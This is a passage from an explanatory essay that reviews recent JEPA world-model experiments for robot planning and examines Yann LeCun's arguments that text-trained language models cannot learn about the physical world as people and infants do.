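The levels differ because they retain different information. A level-1 representation includes the position of the ant's legs, so two images of the ant in the same spot can have quite different representations. Away from the goal, the level-1 distance is almost flat, so the planner has no slope to follow. Higher levels keep the ant's location but drop its legs, which move too fast to predict over long steps, and their distance rises smoothly along the corridors. Similarly, in a four-room world, a randomly teleporting dot, an unpredictable detail like LeCun's leaves and ripples, faded from the higher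 levels while the agent remained.

This abstraction appeared only where some things changed much faster than others. In Push-T and in a task where an arm moves a cube, the fastest changes were less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the higher levels discarded little. Three levels still helped with the cube, but on Push-T the three- and four-level models planned badly, probably because they had too little training data. Models with more levels need longer recordings, and Push-T episodes are short, so the three-level model could use only 58% of the training examples available to a single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

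All four simulations also had a fixed camera and background. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real robot videos with a different scene in each recording, plain LeWorldModel scored zero. Its encoder had kept the background, which is easy to predict, and dropped the robot. They fixed this by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires a small extra network to infer the robot's action from the representations before and after it. With this loss, adding a second level again improved the plans. No robot carried out the plans, and the score measured only how closely a planned path followed a human operator's recorded path.

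### When the encoder drops the robot

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer institute IPA in Stuttgart found the same failure without any change of background. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, they tested LeWorldModel on SLIM, a new set of pushing tasks with several small objects instead of one big block. The model solved 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. The tasks were feasible, since a hand-written program given the exact positions solved every trial outside the hardest group.

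Training rewards low prediction error, and on SLIM an encoder can achieve this by ignoring everything that moves. Random actions change only 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T, so leaving out the pusher and the objects adds little to the error. The predictor can then copy the current representation forward. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it requires the representations to vary but doesn't control what they vary with. When the team changed the simulation so that actions affected more of the image, the unmodified model's success rate rose from 0.5% to 53%.

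This is a problem for LeCun's four training criteria. He expected the compromise between them to keep unpredictable details, such as moving leaves, out of the learned representation, but on SLIM it left out the robot, which a planner needs.

Strohm and colleagues also added an inverse-dynamics loss, and average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. Most of the gain came from tasks where the pusher only had to move to a target zone, which it now did 99% of the time. It succeeded 16% of the time on the hard pushing tasks and still never succeeded on the hardest.

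The repair can also miss things that matter for control. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to read a simulated robot's state from LeWorldModel's representations and could hardly recover the gripper's rotation. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss did not help, but training the encoder on the robot's own joint and position readings made the rotation recoverable. These readings are easy to collect on a robot, but internet video doesn't include them.

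### What more computing adds

Another way to stop an encoder from leaving the robot out of its representation is to freeze the encoder before training the action model. Meta's *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept an updated V-JEPA 2 encoder fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot.

They found that the prediction error L falls predictably with the amount of computing C used in training:

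L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. But the largest models' errors were already close to E, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend on more varied robot data as well as larger models.

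In simulation, skills appeared in order of difficulty. Moving the arm to a given position took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and doing so while holding an object took about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle improved between 10²¹ and 10²² operations. Pushing an object towards a target began to work at about 10²². On the obstacle task, smaller models often beat larger ones when training covered predictions only 2 steps ahead. After the team extended this to 10 steps, larger models did better, as expected.

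On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. V-JEPA 2 had succeeded in 65% to 80% of pick-and-place trials, but it was given the two intermediate photographs, whereas RoboJEPA received only the final one. The setups differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the photographs helped. Still, the largest JEPA predictor yet trained failed most pick-and-place trials when it had to find the intermediate steps itself.

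### The 2022 modules, one by one

The encoders handle perception and are the most developed part of the design. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from video and still images without human labels, as LeCun intended.

**World model.** These systems can all predict the effects of actions, and H-JEPA does so at several time scales. However, their predictors lack the latent variable z, so they would make the same prediction for every car at LeCun's fork in the road. H-JEPA also needs a separate model for each environment, whereas LeCun wanted a single model that adapts to every task.

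**Short-term memory.** The predictors receive a few recent frames. They don't store past states with their costs, which LeCun's critic would need for training.

**Actor.** Most of these systems search for a plan from scratch every time. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the 2022 actor by training a policy together with the world model. The policy can act directly, like LeCun's Mode-1, or propose plans for the world model to refine, as in Mode-2. LeWAM averaged 93.5% success across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. But its policy learns by imitating recorded actions, whereas LeCun wanted the actor to learn from the planner's solutions, which might be better than anything in the recordings.

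**Intrinsic cost.** None of these systems has built-in drives. H-JEPA's top-level cost is the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal image:

C = ‖ŝ_final − s_goal‖²

This is a task objective that the experimenter supplies anew each time. It has no terms for pain, hunger or human distress, and the top level, unlike LeCun's guardrails, doesn't score the states along the way. A delivery robot with this objective would have no reason to avoid pushing through a crowd if the final image matched the goal. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether guardrails would work, or about Byrnes's objections to them.

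Goal images also limit which objectives can be stated, since nobody can photograph something that doesn't exist yet, such as a solar cell still to be invented. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn a sentence into a goal representation. It reached 84% success when the pusher only had to move to a zone, but a single sentence was rarely enough when it had to push an object.

**Critic and curiosity.** None of these JEPAs has a critic. The closest match is TD-MPC, a separate family of world models that predict future reward but need a reward signal for each task. H-JEPA's higher levels perform a small part of a critic's function, because their distances indicate whether the planner is heading towards a remote goal. None of these systems has a curiosity term either. They learn from fixed recordings, so during training they can't seek out situations they predict badly. In the ant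 maze, the exploration came from an existing benchmark's data-collection procedure, which sent the ant in random directions for part of the recordings.

**Configurator.** H-JEPA generates its own subgoals, which V-JEPA 2 could not do. LeCun had already assigned this part of the configurator's work to the hierarchy. No module chooses the final goal or sets up the other modules for a new task. The researchers still supply the goal image and decide how many levels the planner has and how long each level's steps are.

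## Is LeCun right that models trained on text cannot learn as people do?

The JEPA experiments test LeCun's alternative to LLMs on small tasks, but they don't test his view that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, which is why he wants an alternative. That view combines three claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false: text alone holds too little information about the physical world, models that generate tokens (words or pieces of words) can't plan or handle continuous data, and present systems need far more practice than people do.

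LeCun has kept to this view as LLMs have improved. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he called LLMs useful and good with symbols, but said they would not produce real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a September keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, he granted that AI writes code, passes bar exams and wins mathematics olympiads, but summed up its present state as "AI sucks", because nobody has built a general household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere (Chinese translation in 雷峰网, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

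### Does text hold too little about the physical world?

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text an LLM is trained on with what a four-year-old has seen. He gave one version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) and another in his September 2026 keynote.

| | March 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 to 3 |
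| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Data from the child's eyes | 20 million bytes per second | 2 million bytes per second |
| Total vision by age four | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |

Both totals for vision are based on a child having been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. (The Chinese text of the keynote has 60,000 hours, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000.) At 20 million bytes per second, the total is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and at 2 million it is 1.15 × 10¹⁴.

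In the first version, the child took in about 50 times as much data as the text contained, but in the second the amounts are nearly equal, because LeCun raised his estimate for text fivefold and cut his estimate for the eyes tenfold. The lower figure for the eyes is more realistic. In 2006 the neuroscientist Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 million bytes per second for two eyes.

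To show that text holds too little, LeCun must also show that visual data contains knowledge that text lacks, and equal byte totals can't establish this. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more useful information than a byte of vision. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind receive almost no visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason with the help of touch and hearing.

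Redundancy has a use in LeCun's design, since a JEPA can predict one part of a video from another only if the parts share information. But his answer to Fridman, which did not depend on the number of bytes, was that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, perhaps a simulated one, and that language describes our perceptions and mental models only approximately. When people imagine turning a bottle by 90 degrees or build something out of wood, they use a mental model that has little to do with words.

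Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the opposing view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For example, knowing what happens to a car on ice helps a model predict the end of an accident report, even if the report never explains it.

In at least one prediction, LeCun underestimated what a model can infer from text that never states a fact directly. In January 2022 he told Fridman that if you push a table, an object lying on it moves too, and that no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year after LeCun's prediction, GPT-4 could easily reason about such things.

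Some of the best evidence that text reflects the structure of the visual world comes from LeCun himself. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested whether text models and a vision model called DINOv2 represent the same things as similar. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest captions according to the text model and the ten nearest images according to DINOv2, then counted how many matched. With Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, about 1.5 of the ten matched on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

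Balestriero and LeCun's own text JEPA, with only 109 million parameters, reached 1.8. It learned from pairs of captions describing the same scene and needed 42 times fewer examples than next-token prediction to reach the same level of agreement. They conclude that next-token prediction is a "remarkably inefficient" way to learn such representations. This criticizes the training method and weakens the case against text as a source. However, the JEPA had some help from outside language, because someone or something had to know which captions described the same scene. A model can also learn that sofas resemble armchairs without learning what happens when someone pushes one, and the paper's theory does not cover models that predict the effects of actions.

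The leading models of 2026 can't show how much a model can learn from text alone, because they also learn from images and from trial and error with software. A model that correctly answers a question about falling objects may have learned the answer from pictures, and one that fails may be limited by its architecture rather than a lack of data. Even GPT-4 was a doubtful test, since OpenAI had built it to accept images. A clean test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text and the other on the same text plus video, and compare their answers to questions about physical events.

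### Can a model that generates tokens see and plan?

LeCun argued in 2022 that scaling up such models would not be enough, partly because they turn every input into tokens and try to generate the missing ones. This works for text but, he argued, not for video. In 2024 he told Fridman that it was basically a hack to add vision to an LLM in the usual way, by converting images into something like tokens and feeding them in with the text.

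Results from November 2026 give LeCun's argument some support. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. However, the team built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The errors also don't show that tokens are to blame, because too little visual training could produce the same pattern.

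LeCun's second reason was that these models can reason only in very limited ways. They lack abstract latent variables, like the z that identifies the branch at the fork in the road, so they can't explore several interpretations of what they perceive or search for the best actions. He added that setting such a model a goal on the fly is "essentially impossible".

The claim that these systems can't take on a new goal was wrong in practical terms. People now give AI agents a goal in a sentence or two and leave them to work on it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim, although most projects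 still fell below a professional standard.

A narrower version of LeCun's statement still holds. A prompt changes which tokens the model is likely to produce, but it does not define a cost for the model to minimise, as the goal image does in H-JEPA. Whether this matters depends on how much planning a model can do without such a cost.

LeCun told Fridman that LLMs "certainly can't plan" and that they produce one word after another without planning the answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a counterexample in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before writing the first word of that line, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model planned only a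 very short distance ahead, but it did so without a separate search procedure.

Developers add a search step for harder problems. LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does not search, and that generating many answers and picking the best one is "a very primitive form" of search. He thinks systems should search in an abstract, continuous representation, where a planner can follow gradients towards a solution.

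The primitive form has turned out to be powerful. In September 2026, *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after working on it for 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. Wherever the idea came from, the agents completed a very long and correct argument.

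LeCun can fairly reply that thousands of agents with a proof checker are not a pure LLM. But that reply makes his claim less important, since nobody has to use an LLM without those additions. His distinction between mathematics and the physical world is a stronger argument. A proof about fluids consists of symbols, and the agents did not have to look at moving water or predict where a spilled drink would run.

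### Do errors multiply with every token?

In the same 2024 interview, LeCun argued that LLMs are doomed because they build each answer one token at a time. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of T tokens stays correct is then

P = (1 − e)^T

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to a half at about 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and at about 700 with a rate of 0.1%. Seven hundred tokens is roughly a page, so if the agents' errors compounded this way, they could hardly have written a long proof.

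The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, and that Fridman suggested a model might drift back towards the truth. A reply, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, argues that a model that reasons in steps can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

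Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance r of getting back at each step. In the long run, the probability of being on track is

r / (r + e)

With the same error rate of 1% and a made-up recovery rate of 10%, this is 0.10 / 0.11, or 91%, however long the answer is. The disagreement is therefore about how often a model recovers, which researchers can measure.

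A model recovers from a mistake most easily when something outside the model exposes it. If a program crashes or a proof checker rejects a step, the model can try again. LLMs have made some of their most dramatic progress in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run. An essay on a historical dispute has no equivalent check, so a model may build several more paragraphs on a false statement.

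LeCun's architecture has the same problem, because an early mistake by the world model affects every later prediction. His remedy is to replan after every few actions, which is much like what an agent does when it runs its code and reads the error message.

### Do present systems need far more practice than people?

The 2022 paper opens with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun used the example again in September 2026, adding that the teenager rarely crashes while learning. He said companies have billions of hours of driving data and still can't train a car to drive itself everywhere. His other example is a ten-year-old who can clear the table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks. He now defines intelligence by how quickly a person or machine learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn quickly.

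The gap is also large for language. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears 105 million words by the age of four, based on a deliberately generous 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. LeCun puts the public text on the internet at 20 trillion words, about 190,000 times as much.

LeCun's argument that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours doesn't fit well with his comparison of bytes, in which a four-year-old has already taken in as much data as an LLM. If that comparison is right, the teenager is drawing on far more than 20 hours of data. At the rate it assumes, a 17-year-old has been awake for 68,000 hours and has spent them learning how objects move, what roads look like and how other people behave. LeCun agrees, and attributes the teenager's speed to a world model learned earlier. But then a fair comparison should also count what the machine learned earlier.

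Geoffrey Hinton made this reply in a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He said that people used to think humans had some kind of magic that let them learn from few examples, and that the argument fails once you give a trained LLM something new to do: "It can learn new tasks extremely quickly." If a user puts a few examples of an unfamiliar format into a prompt, the model will usually follow that format.

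Hinton's reply is strongest for text-based tasks. No LLM has learned to drive from 20 hours of lessons, and LeCun's models aren't yet close to doing so either. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and then on dozens of hours of robot recordings just to move cups and boxes.

Some leading figures on the scaling side now accept much of LeCun's complaint. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but not why they learn mathematics and programming so well. Those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He therefore suspected that people have a better way of learning.

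The safety record of driverless cars, sometimes cited against LeCun's driving example, is evidence that they are reliable but doesn't show that they learned from little practice. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. LeCun says that the most capable driverless cars depend on a great deal of hand-built engineering, including explicit models of the world. Also in November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation in which he expects people to do better.

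### How much do infants learn by watching?

LeCun assumes that people get most of their early knowledge by observation. His main evidence is Emmanuel Dupoux's chart of when infants begin to understand basic facts about the world. They understand within the first few months that hidden objects still exist, and they understand gravity and inertia at around nine months. LeCun argues that babies under three months must learn mostly by watching because they can hardly grasp objects. But the chart shows only when infants pass each test, not whether their understanding came from watching, from acting, or partly from something innate.

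Some learning clearly needs little action. Dupoux and colleagues describe experiments in which six-month-olds could tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they could do this only with human faces. Similarly, between 6 and 12 months, infants get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing those of other languages.

Infants learn to walk by rolling, crawling, wobbling and improving through trial and error, rather than by first copying the adults around them. Action also seems to help them understand what they see. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that toys would stick to them. Infants who had used the mittens were then more sensitive to which toy an adult was reaching for, while infants who watched the adult before trying the mittens were not. LeCun's own example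 of learning about gravity also involves acting. He told Manyika that eight-month-olds in highchairs will systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall.

Infants are also born with some useful structure. They turn towards faces almost from birth, and even children with hearing loss start making exploratory sounds. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argued in 2007 that humans are born with several systems of "core knowledge", including one for objects and how they move. If Spelke and Kinzler are right, infants don't have to learn everything on Dupoux's chart from scratch.

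Scaling proponents use this to defend the amount of data LLMs need. They argue that pretraining has to replace evolution as well as childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair. The argument has some merit, but evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each would fit into roughly 750 megabytes. Much of what the genome provides is probably a good way of learning, along with drives and reflexes that lead the infant to useful experiences. Dupoux and colleagues accept that a machine would need such a starting point too, so they propose to evolve one in simulation.

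In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a machine without that head start could learn from a child's own experience. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking time, from a camera the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. When given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did nearly as well as CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet.

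The network had no built-in knowledge of objects and took no actions, so the result supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot by watching. But it learned the names of common things, such as balls and cars, and was not tested on gravity or hidden objects. The child had also decided where to look and what to pick up, so the network learned from views that the child's actions had selected.
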